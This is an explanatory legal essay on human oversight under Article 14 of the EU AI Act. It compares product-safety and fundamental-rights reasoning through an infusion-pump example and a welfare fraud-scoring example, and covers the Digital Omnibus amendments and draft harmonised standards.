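# Product safety and fundamental rights as purposes of human oversight in the EU AI Act

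## What Article 14 requires and whom it protects

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. The Act bans a short list of practices and sets transparency duties for some other systems. Its heaviest requirements, which include human oversight, apply to high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14, whoever builds a high-risk AI system must design it so that people can oversee it in use. The aim of this oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. These fundamental rights are the ones in the EU's Charter, such as non-discrimination, privacy, good administration and an effective remedy.

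*Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) traces the idea of human oversight back before the Act, to an expert group set up by the European Commission and then to the Commission's White Paper of 2020. The expert group treated oversight as one safeguard among several and thought that intensive testing could make up for weak oversight. The White Paper gave four examples of oversight: a person approves an output before it takes effect, a person reviews it afterwards, a person watches the system as it runs and can correct or disable it, or the designers build in limits at which the system hands over to a human. The first two suit decisions about people and the last two suit machines, and Article 14 has traces of both.

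### The provider, the deployer, the overseer and the affected person

The Act divides most of the responsibility between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. One organisation can be both, so a ministry that develops its own AI system and then uses it has both sets of duties.

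The overseer is the natural person to whom the deployer assigns human oversight, usually a member of its staff. The legislature gave this person no title, and the Act's definitions cover neither the overseer nor the affected person, who is the patient, job applicant or benefit claimant affected by the system's output. Affected persons in the Union come within the Act's scope, and under the European Commission's *Article 26* the deployer must tell people when it uses certain high-risk AI systems to make or help make decisions about them. Oversight protects affected persons, but Article 14 gives them no powers of their own, so they depend on the provider, the deployer and the overseer for that protection.

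### Two routes into the high-risk class

Article 6 sets out two ways an AI system can be high-risk. The first concerns products covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and if an independent body must assess the product before it goes on sale. Such a system is an Annex I system. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* notes that simple medical devices that manufacturers certify themselves are not in this class.

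For example, a hospital infusion pump might deliver a strong opioid painkiller into a patient's vein, with an AI component adjusting the flow based on the patient's breathing and heart rate. The manufacturer is the provider, the hospital is the deployer, a ward nurse is the overseer and the patient is the affected person. The AI component counts as a safety component because its failure would endanger the patient. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, kept that test but narrowed the definition by excluding components that serve only convenience, efficiency or similar ends. Software that only predicted when the pump's battery would need replacing might now fall outside the definition, provided that its failure endangered nobody.

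The other route needs no physical product. Annex III lists uses of AI, including hiring, credit scoring, welfare and policing, and a system for one of those uses is an Annex III system. Suppose a welfare agency buys a tool that scores each benefit application for the likelihood of fraud or error and flags the highest-scoring ones for investigation. The software company is the provider, the agency is the deployer, a caseworker is the overseer, and the applicants are the affected persons.

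A system that profiles natural persons is always high-risk, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The software company's tool uses personal data to score applicants, which is profiling. The company therefore could not rely on the Act's exemption for some Annex III systems that perform preparatory tasks, even if the tool only helps prepare a human decision.

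The two routes also have different start dates. Providers must comply with Article 14 from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. Deployers' duties under Article 26 start on the same dates. The Digital Omnibus postponed both sets of duties, and the European Parliament and Council said this was because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to be set up.

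For the pump, even the later date is provisional. MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* reports that during the Omnibus negotiations, the European Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements for products into the laws on those products, while the Council wanted both sets of rules to apply in parallel. Under the compromise, medical devices stayed under the Act, but the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where it will limit particular requirements for Annex I systems, including Article 14. It can limit them only where product law already gives equal or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall.

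A separate reform, proposed by the Commission in December 2025, could go further. It would move medical devices to a part of Annex I where, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains, very few of the Act's provisions would still apply to them. On 3 December 2026, the Parliament's health committee voted on the reform, and TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing bodies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. If the proposal becomes law in its original form, the nurse's role will rest mainly on medical device law, while the caseworker's will still rest on Article 14.

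### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14. The July 2026 consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* is the same as the 2024 text.

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design and develop a high-risk AI system, including its interface, so that natural persons can effectively oversee it for as long as it is in use. Giving a person a part in the procedure may not make oversight effective. For example, a caseworker who is shown a score and an "approve" button may have no way to tell whether the score is sound. The Act contains no measure of effectiveness, and technical standards will have to supply most of the detail.

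Paragraph 2 says that oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The paragraph covers risks from both a system's intended purpose and its reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider specifies the intended purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. For example, if a tool is intended to select files for a closer look, an agency that treated every flag as proof of fraud would be misusing it, and a provider could easily foresee that misuse.

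Paragraph 2 also stresses risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. Oversight is therefore partly a safeguard against what product lawyers call residual risk. The expert group took a similar view, but also allowed more testing to take the place of supervision.

Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, such as an alarm or a maximum dose that the pump cannot exceed. It can also identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a rule that a caseworker reads the whole file before any investigation opens. The provider must describe the measures in the instructions for use, which the deployer must follow. A software company that has no contact with claimants therefore decides,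 at least in outline, what oversight in the benefit office consists of.

Paragraph 4 turns to the overseer. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the overseer has five abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate". In the two examples they would come to something like this:

| Ability under Article 14(4) | Nurse with the infusion pump | Caseworker with the scoring tool |
|---|---|---|
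| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it and detect anomalies | Knows when the breathing sensor is unreliable and checks the flow against the prescription | Knows which data feed the score and how often flags turn out to be wrong |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Looks at the patient as well as the display | Forms a view of the file before looking at the score |
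| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Understands why the pump has raised or lowered the dose | Treats a high score as a reason to check, not as a finding of fraud |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Sets the dose by hand | Clears a flagged application for payment |
| (e) Intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state | Stops the infusion | Switches off the scoring, if the software and the agency allow it |

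Automation bias, in point (b), is the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A caseworker shows it when she sees "high risk" at the top of a file and then reads each gap in the paperwork as a sign of fraud. It can also work by omission, as when a nurse assumes all is well because no alarm has sounded. The legislature was most concerned about systems that give information or recommendations for human decisions, which describes the scoring tool better than the pump. But the provider only has to enable the overseer to stay aware of the tendency, and a person who is aware of a bias can still be influenced by it.

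Point (e) fits the painkiller infusion better than the benefit office. Stopping the infusion leaves the patient in pain but breathing, which is a safe state of a kind. A safe state is harder to identify for the benefit office. If the caseworker halts the tool, new applications go forward without a score, but people it has already flagged remain under investigation until somebody reopens their files.

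Article 14(5) adds that, for remote biometric identification, two people must normally confirm a match before the deployer acts on it.

### Who may be an overseer

Article 14 concerns the system, while the deployer chooses who oversees it. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to natural persons with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The Act defines none of these four terms. A lack of authority is perhaps the hardest to notice. For example, a caseworker may have an "override" button but also a manager who asks her to justify each use of it. She can formally disagree with the tool, but unlike agreeing, this takes her time and may lose her goodwill.

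The Act's requirement for trained overseers is stricter than its general rule on staff. The original Act obliged providers and deployers to ensure that their employees had a sufficient level of AI literacy, but since the Omnibus they need only take measures to support it. However, Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so the agency or hospital decides how many files a caseworker handles in a day or how many pumps a nurse watches in a night.

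All these duties bind organisations. The provider must enable and the deployer must assign, but neither article obliges the overseer to override anything.

### Three interests and one set of tools

Paragraph 2 names health, safety and fundamental rights together, and paragraph 4 gives a single list of abilities for all three. None of the abilities is specific to rights. The list does not mention, for instance, comparing how a system treats different groups of people or hearing the affected person's side. The flexibility comes from the words "commensurate" and "appropriate and proportionate". A conscientious provider could use it to give the agency a monthly report on flags and errors by group, as a measure for the deployer to carry out under paragraph 3. Article 14 does not rule this out, but it does not plainly require it either, and a provider could work through all five abilities without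 thinking of it.

How much this matters depends on the harm. The pump's central danger is an opioid overdose, which would slow one patient's breathing within minutes. The nurse would notice from an alarm or the patient's colour, and she need not understand the AI component to know that something is wrong, stop the pump and call a doctor. A different fault, such as slightly under-dosing heavier patients, might go unnoticed at any single bedside for months.

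The scoring tool can do harm in at least two ways. One is by flagging an honest applicant, perhaps because it has counted her income twice. The harm begins when the agency withholds her payment and asks for her bank statements. She notices the delay but may not connect it with a score. The caseworker may notice the mistake, since a careful reader can find it in the file.

Now suppose that the tool wrongly flags six in every hundred honest applicants who were born abroad and three in every hundred of the rest. This is a group disparity, a difference in outcomes or error rates between groups that becomes measurable only over many decisions. Honest applicants born abroad face twice the risk of a needless investigation from the tool's first day, but no single file contains the evidence. Somebody would have to count the flags over thousands of applications and know where the applicants were born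 and which of them were honest. In the preamble to the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council warned that biased scoring tools for public permits and licences can exclude certain groups from public services.

Article 14 gives the nurse and the caseworker the same role and requires their provider to give them the same five abilities. The nurse has to see a hazard and stop it. The caseworker has to protect each applicant's rights and, on the wording of paragraph 2, the rights of all the applicants together, although she sees only one file at a time. This raises the question of whether one overseer, with one set of tools, can serve both purposes.

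## How product-safety law uses a human operator

Factories, hospitals and power stations have long relied on a trained person to watch a machine, notice when something is wrong and stop it. Article 14 gives the nurse the same job. The AI Act places this person within the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common system of product law. According to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft quality-management standard from two European standards bodies, the Act regulates AI through this product-safety system. The benefit-scoring tool is therefore legally a product, much as the pump is.

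### From legal requirement to CE marking

Under the framework, the legislature sets essential requirements, which name a result and leave the method open. In the AI Act these are Articles 8 to 15, for example Article 14's requirement of effective oversight. The Commission then asks the European standards bodies to write harmonised standards with the technical detail. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the Official Journal, anyone who follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities must assume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show that it does not. Following a standard is voluntary. The software company could devise its own oversight measures for the scoring tool, but it would then have to demonstrate, without the presumption, that they satisfy Article 14.

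Before selling the system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment. For the pump, a notified body, which is an independent organisation designated by a national authority, examines the device under medical device law and checks the AI Act's requirements in the same procedure. The scoring tool's provider does the assessment itself, by reviewing its own quality management system and technical documentation. Nobody outside the company has to check whether a caseworker could effectively oversee the tool. The same is true of almost all Annex III systems. In the preamble to the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council note that biometric systems are currently the only ones on that list for which notified bodies need a designation.

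Outside checks before sale therefore apply mostly to physical products, where the main danger is injury. Most systems that help decide about jobs, loans and benefits get no such check. Some physical products can also avoid one. If product law lets a manufacturer rely on harmonised standards instead of a notified body, the manufacturer keeps that choice when the product contains high-risk AI.

After the assessment, the provider signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking, which is digital if the system is only software. From then on, market surveillance authorities can demand documents, test the system and order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it.

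Whether a product must meet the new requirements depends largely on when it first goes on the market. If a manufacturer lawfully sells even one pump of a given model before 2 August 2028, it can generally keep selling that model without meeting the requirements as long as the design stays the same. A scoring tool on sale before its own start date has a similar exemption, but because public authorities use it, its provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by a network of digital rights groups and several allies, objects that such rules reward providers for getting systems onto the market before the deadline.

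Under this regime, providers largely have to show procedure and paperwork. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) divides Articles 9 to 15 into 87 separate requirements. Four raters sorted these by whether they addressed a risk specific to AI, prescribed a process or required a document. Only a minority addressed an AI-specific risk. All eight researchers work at Siemens, an industrial group with a commercial interest in these rules, and the raters were AI specialists, not lawyers. But the counting rules are explicit, and the result is consistent with product law, which makes manufacturers organise their own safety work and keep the evidence.

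### The overseer's place in the order of safety measures

Article 9 sets out how the provider must manage risk, and the Omnibus left it unchanged. The provider has to work through these steps, and repeat them over the system's life:

1. Identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse.
2. Remove or reduce the risks through design, as far as this is technically feasible.
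3. Add measures to control the risks that it cannot remove.
4. Give deployers the information they need and, where appropriate, training.
5. Judge whether the residual risk is acceptable, for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

Engineers in older fields would recognise this order. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer starts with safe design, then takes protective measures such as alarms, and only then turns to warnings and training. The Machinery Regulation also begins with inherently safe design, followed by guards and other protective devices, and ends with telling users about the remaining risks and what training or protective equipment they need. Warnings come last because people tire and get distracted, and a guard over a blade still protects a worker who hasn't read the warning label or has forgotten it.

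The draft standard for Article 9, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is also based on product-safety-focused risk management, according to its introduction. It contains a "hierarchy of risk control" and takes its definition of a risk management file from the international standard for medical devices. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

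Human oversight comes late in this order. Article 14(2) directs it "in particular" at risks that remain once the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Those requirements include Article 9, which obliges the provider to design risks out first, so the overseer mainly handles the risks that engineers could not remove. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from a German technical association, likewise describes oversight as one of several risk controls that the provider must implement and verify within its risk management system.

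However, the words "in particular" also allow for oversight of other risks, and some oversight measures, such as an alarm or a dose limit, are part of the design. Product law leaves reliance on a person's attention until late, rather than oversight as a whole.

The infusion pump illustrates these steps. The manufacturer first identifies how an opioid overdose could happen. For example, the breathing sensor might slip and send a false reading, and the AI component might treat this as a sign of pain and raise the flow. The manufacturer can reduce this risk in the design by letting the component lower the flow freely but raise it only within the prescribed range. As a control measure, it can add a second sensor that stops the flow automatically when breathing slows, and an alarm to call the nurse. Finally, it tells the hospital in the instructions when the sensors are unreliable, how quickly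 somebody must respond to an alarm and what training that person needs.

To illustrate the last step with invented figures, suppose that the basic design would cause a dangerous overdose in one infusion in 1,000, that the control measures cut this to one in 20,000, and that nurses catch nine in ten of the remaining cases in time. The residual risk is then one in 200,000, and the manufacturer has to decide whether the pain relief justifies it.

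This calculation represents the nurse only by her nine-in-ten success rate. If the night shift leaves her with so many patients that she catches only half of the cases, the risk rises to one in 40,000, five times what the manufacturer judged acceptable, even though the pump has not changed. Article 9 does not require the manufacturer to fix the ward's staffing, because it covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information.

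### When stopping the machine prevents the harm

The nurse can catch nine overdoses in ten, or any at all, only under the conditions that let an operator intervene effectively. The Act does not list these conditions, but four of them follow from the pump example, and safety rules in other fields reflect several of them.

The operator must be able to notice that something has gone wrong. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, expects plants to have adequate means of monitoring their condition, so that staff can take any necessary safety action in normal running and in an accident. On a hospital ward, the signs are an alarm, slow breathing and the patient's colour.

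A person must also have enough time to notice the sign, decide what to do and act before the harm occurs. Someone responding to an opioid overdose usually has a few minutes. A factory press can close on a hand in a fraction of a second, so machinery designers fit guards rather than rely on a colleague's warning.

The operator also needs a safe state to move the system into, and has to know what it is. NASA's *HR-42*, a requirement for crewed spacecraft, obliges designers to let the crew manually override automation, but only when the switch to manual control will not itself cause a catastrophe. Stopping the painkiller pump is safe in this sense, but stopping a ventilator may kill the patient. EU machinery law requires an emergency stop on most machines but similarly exempts those where one would not reduce the risk. The emergency stop must back up other safeguards, not replace them.

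Finally, the harm must be traceable to one event, so that one act can end it. The nurse can end the overdose by stopping the pump, without knowing how the same model is working in other wards.

Many ordinary product hazards fail at least one of these conditions. One example is the pump that slightly under-doses heavier patients. The nurse sees a patient in pain, which is common after surgery, and perhaps raises the dose by hand. This helps that patient but leaves the fault in the pump. The pattern would show up only if somebody compared doses, pain scores and body weights across many patients.

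Rare faults cause a different difficulty, because the operator has no experience of them. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave massive overdoses to six known patients between 1985 and 1987. One of its software faults appeared only when an operator corrected an entry within a few seconds. At a Texas hospital in 1986, the console showed a cryptic error code and a dose reading that was far too low. The operator was used to such codes and pressed the key to continue. She was competent, attentive and able to stop the machine, but nothing on the console showed her that the patient had received an overdose.

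Product law has other ways to deal with slow and rare faults: testing before sale, the manufacturer's monitoring of its products in use, and recalls. Product safety, like fundamental rights, therefore involves harms that are visible only in statistics and that a single overseer is unlikely to notice. A safety engineer would not expect the nurse to discover the under-dosing, and would consider it a design error to rely on her to do so.

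### The draft standard on human oversight

A provider that wants to know what "effective" oversight means in practice will look for a harmonised standard. The draft for Article 14 is now prEN 18229-3. Older guidance, including VDE's article and the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, cites prEN 18229-1, which then covered logging, transparency and human oversight together. Each of the three subjects now has its own part, according to the list of standards on Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. The risk management draft of May 2026 still refers to the combined version.

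DIN, the German standards body, published the German edition of the oversight draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026 and took public comments until 7 October. The draft still needs a final text, approval by the national standards bodies and citation by the Commission before it can give anyone a presumption of conformity. The process has been slow so far. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), the Commission announced the first citation of a standard for the Act only on 19 October 2026, and that standard, EN 18286, concerns quality management.

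In November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho also asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards organisations develop AI standards, according to the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The oversight draft's structure closely follows the operator model. It ties oversight to risk management through risk scenarios and a "reaction timeframe", with a separate clause for cases where it is technically impossible for a human to intervene in real time. Another clause covers overload and conflict, such as a nurse might face on a busy night. The draft also sets requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for moving the system into a safe state. Its clause on testing for automation bias would go further than the awareness that Article 14 requires.

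When the provider leaves measures to the deployer, a clause headed "Limitations on residual risk" applies. The clause could matter a lot in the pump example if it stops manufacturers from making an unsafe design look acceptable by assuming an unusually vigilant nurse.

The draft distinguishes between continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert and retrospective review. The nurse would use the first two. Retrospective review is the most promising for the benefit office, because a reviewer could in principle examine a thousand flags together. But none of the draft's headings mentions fundamental rights, discrimination or comparisons between groups. Judging by its structure, the draft sorts oversight by timing and technical function, regardless of the interest at stake.

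The main text of the draft risk management standard puts health, safety and fundamental rights through the same process and uses the Act's definition of risk for all three. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) presents this breadth as a strength and adds that the standard explicitly considers the needs of vulnerable people. The draft does distinguish rights from safety in a separate annex on fundamental rights, which covers variation in how rights are protected and how to set criteria for acceptable interference with them. The annex is informative, so it offers guidance that a provider can comply with the standard without applying. Whether a technical standard can settle such questions is disputed.

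The scoring tool's unequal error rates would be closer to the subject of another draft standard, prEN 18283, which covers bias. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reports that in July 2026 this draft had gone to the Commission and was still awaiting public consultation.

### What the Omnibus returns to product law

These standards support a law that protects both safety and fundamental rights. The Digital Omnibus moved part of the safety work back towards product-specific laws.

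One amendment narrows the definition of a safety component. The definition covers components whose failure would endanger people or property and components with a safety function, but a component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. A second amendment excludes products that need an outside assessment only for reasons other than health and safety, such as radio interference. Fundamental rights have never been part of this test. A product's AI is classed as high-risk because it could injure somebody, and Article 14's requirement for oversight that also protects rights applies only after that classification.

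The European Parliament and Council said they changed the definition because the old one was unclear and risked making too many systems high-risk. EDRi replies that providers could now present a system with serious effects on workers as a mere efficiency tool. As EDRi acknowledges, the failure test limits this danger, because a component whose malfunction would hurt people is covered whatever the provider calls it. But the test does not cover harm from a component that works as intended, such as software that speeds up an assembly line until workers injure their wrists.

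Another change, the new Article 2(13), lets the Commission limit requirements that product law already matches. The Commission would have a plausible case for doing so on the pump's safety, because medical device law already requires infusion devices to have means of preventing or indicating a dangerous error in the amount delivered. That law deals less fully with a pump that relieves pain less well in one ethnic group than in another.

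On what seems the better reading of Article 2(13), the Commission could set aside only the part of Article 14 that duplicates product law's safety protection. It may limit a requirement only "to the extent that" product law offers equivalent protection, and the Act's overall level of protection must not fall. However, Article 2(13) refers to equivalent protection of "health, safety or fundamental rights". If the "or" means that equivalent protection of safety is enough, the Commission could set aside Article 14 for the pump altogether. The hospital would still have to assign a competent nurse, because Article 26 is not among the provisions that the Commission can limit in this way.

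### Machinery and the aim of protecting rights

The Omnibus went further for machinery, moving the Machinery Regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where the Commission's separate reform would also put medical devices. Article 14 does not apply directly to products in Section B. Instead, the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, together with its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. But they must do so in the form of "health and safety requirements".

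The Parliament and the Council gave three official reasons for the move: the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation might overlap, machinery is a sector with its own characteristics, and companies needed simpler rules. They also insisted that the new requirements give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. The proposal's title in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) mentions the AI Act and aviation law but not machinery, which suggests that the move arose in negotiation and not from the Commission.

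EDRi attributes the move to pressure from industry and the German government. It mainly objects that machinery law was never meant to deal with bias, surveillance, the monitoring of workers or their ability to challenge decisions. It concedes that the result is narrower than the most far-reaching proposals, which would have moved many more products.

What happens to Article 14's aim of protecting fundamental rights depends on how the Commission writes it into machinery law. The abilities Article 14 requires of the overseer should carry over fairly easily, since understanding a machine, overriding it and stopping it safely are familiar ideas in that law. The rights aim is harder to carry over. The Commission must take the AI Act's objectives into account, including fundamental rights, and the preamble to the Omnibus lists bias first among the AI-specific risks that the Act addresses to complement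 product law. Yet a delegated act can change only non-essential elements of a law, so the Commission could hardly use one to give the Machinery Regulation a new purpose. The most likely outcome is a rule on human oversight that mentions only health and safety.

Health and safety requirements alone would address some harms to fundamental rights but do little about others. Suppose a factory press has a camera that stops it when a hand comes near, and the camera detects dark skin less reliably. This is unequal treatment, but workers could also lose fingers, so a health and safety requirement should cover it. Now suppose the same camera records how often each worker pauses, and the manager uses the figures to decide whom to dismiss. No one is physically injured, so a health and safety requirement would do little to help.

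Monitoring and evaluating workers is one of the uses in Annex III, so a separate tool for that purpose would still be an Annex III system, and Article 14 would apply in full. This weakens EDRi's objection here. The objection is stronger when one system both guards the press and monitors the worker. The preamble to the Omnibus addresses such overlaps with Annex III only for Section A products, and only for the conformity assessment.

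Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act. The draft standard on oversight, prEN 18229-3, may therefore shape machines to which Article 14 no longer directly applies. However, the delegated acts need not reflect Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, and the Machinery Regulation is addressed mainly to manufacturers. A factory owner has duties under workplace-safety law, including training workers to use equipment safely. But if AI is high-risk only as part of a machine, the AI Act will not require the owner to give anyone the authority to overrule it.

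## Why a rights violation is not a product hazard

The AI Act uses the word "risk" for both product hazards and rights violations, and Article 14 requires human oversight to aim to prevent or minimise it. But the two call for different assessments. A manufacturer judges whether a pump is safe enough by estimating how often it will hurt someone and how badly. To decide whether a welfare agency violated someone's rights, a court asks whether the agency interfered with a right and, if so, whether it can justify doing so.

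### How EU law tests a limit on a right

Most rights in the Charter are not absolute. Article 52(1) of the European Union's Charter (2012) lets a public body limit them, for example by checking a claimant's bank statements, on five conditions:

1. The limitation has a basis in law.
2. It respects the essence of the right.
3. It genuinely serves an aim of general interest that the EU recognises, or protects the rights of others.
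4. It is necessary, so no milder measure would achieve the aim about as well.
5. It is proportionate, so the gain outweighs the burden on the people affected.

A limitation that fails any of these conditions violates the right, however well it meets the others. For example, an agency cannot make up for a missing legal basis by catching a lot of fraud.

Koen Lenaerts, the President of the EU's Court of Justice, argues in *Limits on Limitations* (2019), written in a personal capacity, that the condition about essence involves no weighing. He thinks courts should check this condition before they consider proportionality, because nothing can justify taking away the core of a right. His main example is *Schrems*, a 2015 judgment on transfers of personal data to the United States. The Court found that American authorities had general access to the content of people's communications and that the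 people concerned had no legal remedy. It struck down the Commission decision that allowed the transfers without weighing privacy against national security.

A year earlier, in *Digital Rights Ireland*, the Court had struck down an EU law on storing phone and internet records. It found the law disproportionate, even though the law left the essence of privacy intact because it did not cover the content of communications. *Preserving the Essence of Fundamental Rights under Article 52(1) of the Charter* describes a debate between this absolute view, which separates a right's essence from proportionality, and a relative view, in which the essence itself depends on weighing the right against other interests.

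The Charter binds the EU's institutions, but it binds Member States only when they implement EU law (Article 51, reproduced in the EU Fundamental Rights Agency's *Title VII General provisions*). A welfare agency using the scoring tool is probably implementing EU law, because the AI Act and EU data protection law govern what it does.

According to *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey et al., 2025), the Court has recognised only a few Charter rights, including non-discrimination and an effective remedy, that individuals can rely on directly against private parties such as employers and banks. It has refused this status to workers' right to information and consultation, and the status of most other rights is unclear. People affected by a private deployer therefore depend largely on more specific laws, such as those on equal treatment and data protection.

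### Acceptable risk and justified interference

Product-safety law developed around the people who buy and use products. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, for instance, aims to protect consumers' health and safety, and some product laws also protect patients or anyone standing near a machine. But the pump's patient is in a different position from the welfare applicant. He runs a very small risk of an overdose in return for pain relief, so the manufacturer can weigh his risk against his benefit. The honest applicant gets little or nothing from the tool. She risks a needless investigation while the agency keeps the savings, and she cannot take her application elsewhere.

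The two kinds of law also differ in what they count as harm. An injury is a physical fact that a doctor can establish without knowing any law. A rights violation depends on reasons and legal authority as well as effects. An agency that lawfully stops a fraudulent claim does not violate the claimant's rights, even if the claimant can then no longer pay the rent. But if the agency feeds an honest claimant's medical records into the tool without a legal basis, it violates her rights to privacy and data protection, even if she is paid on time and never finds out. A caseworker who looked only for hardship would worry about the first case and miss the second.

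Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, examine whether the Act's definition of risk can cover rights at all. The most familiar way to combine probability and severity is expected risk:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here E is a harmful event, P(E) is its probability, s(E) is its severity, and the sum covers all such events. For the pump, the manufacturer can name the events, and nobody disputes that a fatal overdose is severe. Every part of the formula is harder to apply to rights violations.

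The probability depends on what counts as the event. If a tool wrongly flags four in every hundred honest applicants, a provider could truthfully report either a 4% chance that it wrongly flags a particular honest applicant or a practically 100% chance that it wrongly flags at least one within a year.

The severity of rights violations has no common unit. Money is a poor measure of lost freedom of expression, and the Commission concluded in its impact assessment for the Act that it could not express the effects on fundamental rights in money. Courts sometimes do put a price on a violation, and Gasiola and colleagues mention a case in which an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 for unlawfully transferring a person's data to a third country. Multiplying severity by probability causes a further problem, because even a grave violation looks minor if it is improbable enough.

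Gasiola and colleagues nevertheless think rights and risk calculations are compatible. They would rank violations by severity instead of pricing them, consider severity before probability, and weigh the result against the system's purpose and the costs of regulation. They find the same priority in the Act, which bans some practices because of the harm they do to people, largely regardless of how often it occurs.

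This is a good account of how the legislature sorted AI systems into classes, but it is less helpful to a provider judging a single system under Article 9. The provider can rank a delayed payment as less serious than a wrongful dismissal, but cannot determine from that ranking how many delayed payments are acceptable, or whether the agency had the right to cause any.

Article 9 also lets the provider, which wants to sell the system, judge which risks are acceptable. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which a company chooses whichever method produces a low risk estimate. For example, it could estimate the probability of a harm only from past observations and then collect as few observations as possible. A company that never learns where applicants were born can't observe a disparity by country of birth. Under the Charter, by contrast, the body that limits a right must justify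 the limit, and a court can overrule it.

Finally, a system can violate rights while doing exactly what its designers intended. Product law covers a similar case, in which a machine injures people because of a bad design rather than a malfunction. A better design usually fixes that problem, but some rights violations get worse as the technology improves. For example, the Act bans AI that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and a perfectly accurate system would intrude on employees more than an inaccurate one.

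### The scoring tool under both tests

Suppose 10,000 honest people apply for benefits in a year, and 2,000 of them were born abroad. As before, the tool wrongly flags 6% of those born abroad, which is 120 people, and 3% of the other 8,000, which is 240. That is 360 people in total, or 3.6%. If the accuracy specification allows 5%, the tool meets it, and there is no malfunction to detect.

Suppose that a second version of the tool would wrongly flag 4.5% of each group, or 450 people in total. If every needless investigation is equally severe, the first version has the lower expected risk because it leads to 90 fewer of them. This calculation leaves out who is investigated. A conscientious provider would list discrimination as a separate risk, since Article 9 covers fundamental rights, but it would still have to decide how much discrimination was acceptable.

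Under the Charter, the agency would first need a law that clearly allowed it to profile applicants, and a contract with the software company would not count as one. Applicants would also need a way to challenge the consequences of a flag in court. Without it, the agency might deny them the essence of the right to an effective remedy, as in *Schrems*. Preventing fraud is plainly a legitimate aim.

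Necessity would probably be the hardest condition to meet. Suppose the gap comes mainly from one input, money transfers from abroad, and that without it the tool would wrongly flag 4% of applicants born abroad instead of 6% and would find almost as much fraud. The agency could then hardly argue that it needed the input. But if removing the input let half the fraud through, the agency would have a serious argument, and a court would have to weigh the fraud prevented against the burden on applicants born abroad.

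Equality law raises similar questions, because a neutral practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Lawyers might also argue about whether the group is protected. The Charter's list of grounds is open and includes ethnic origin, but in *Jyske Finans* (2017) the Court of Justice held that country of birth does not by itself establish ethnic origin. So the applicants might have to show that the extra flags fall on particular ethnic groups.

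The tool's accuracy figure cannot show whether it discriminates, and a court could find even a more accurate version discriminatory.

### Almada and Petit's critique

Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, describe the Act as a hybrid of two traditions in EU law, product safety and the protection of fundamental rights. They argue that the combination can fail if it does not account for the structural differences between the two. They draw on three themes from earlier writing on law and technology: the pacing problem, the regulatory lens and institutional path dependence.

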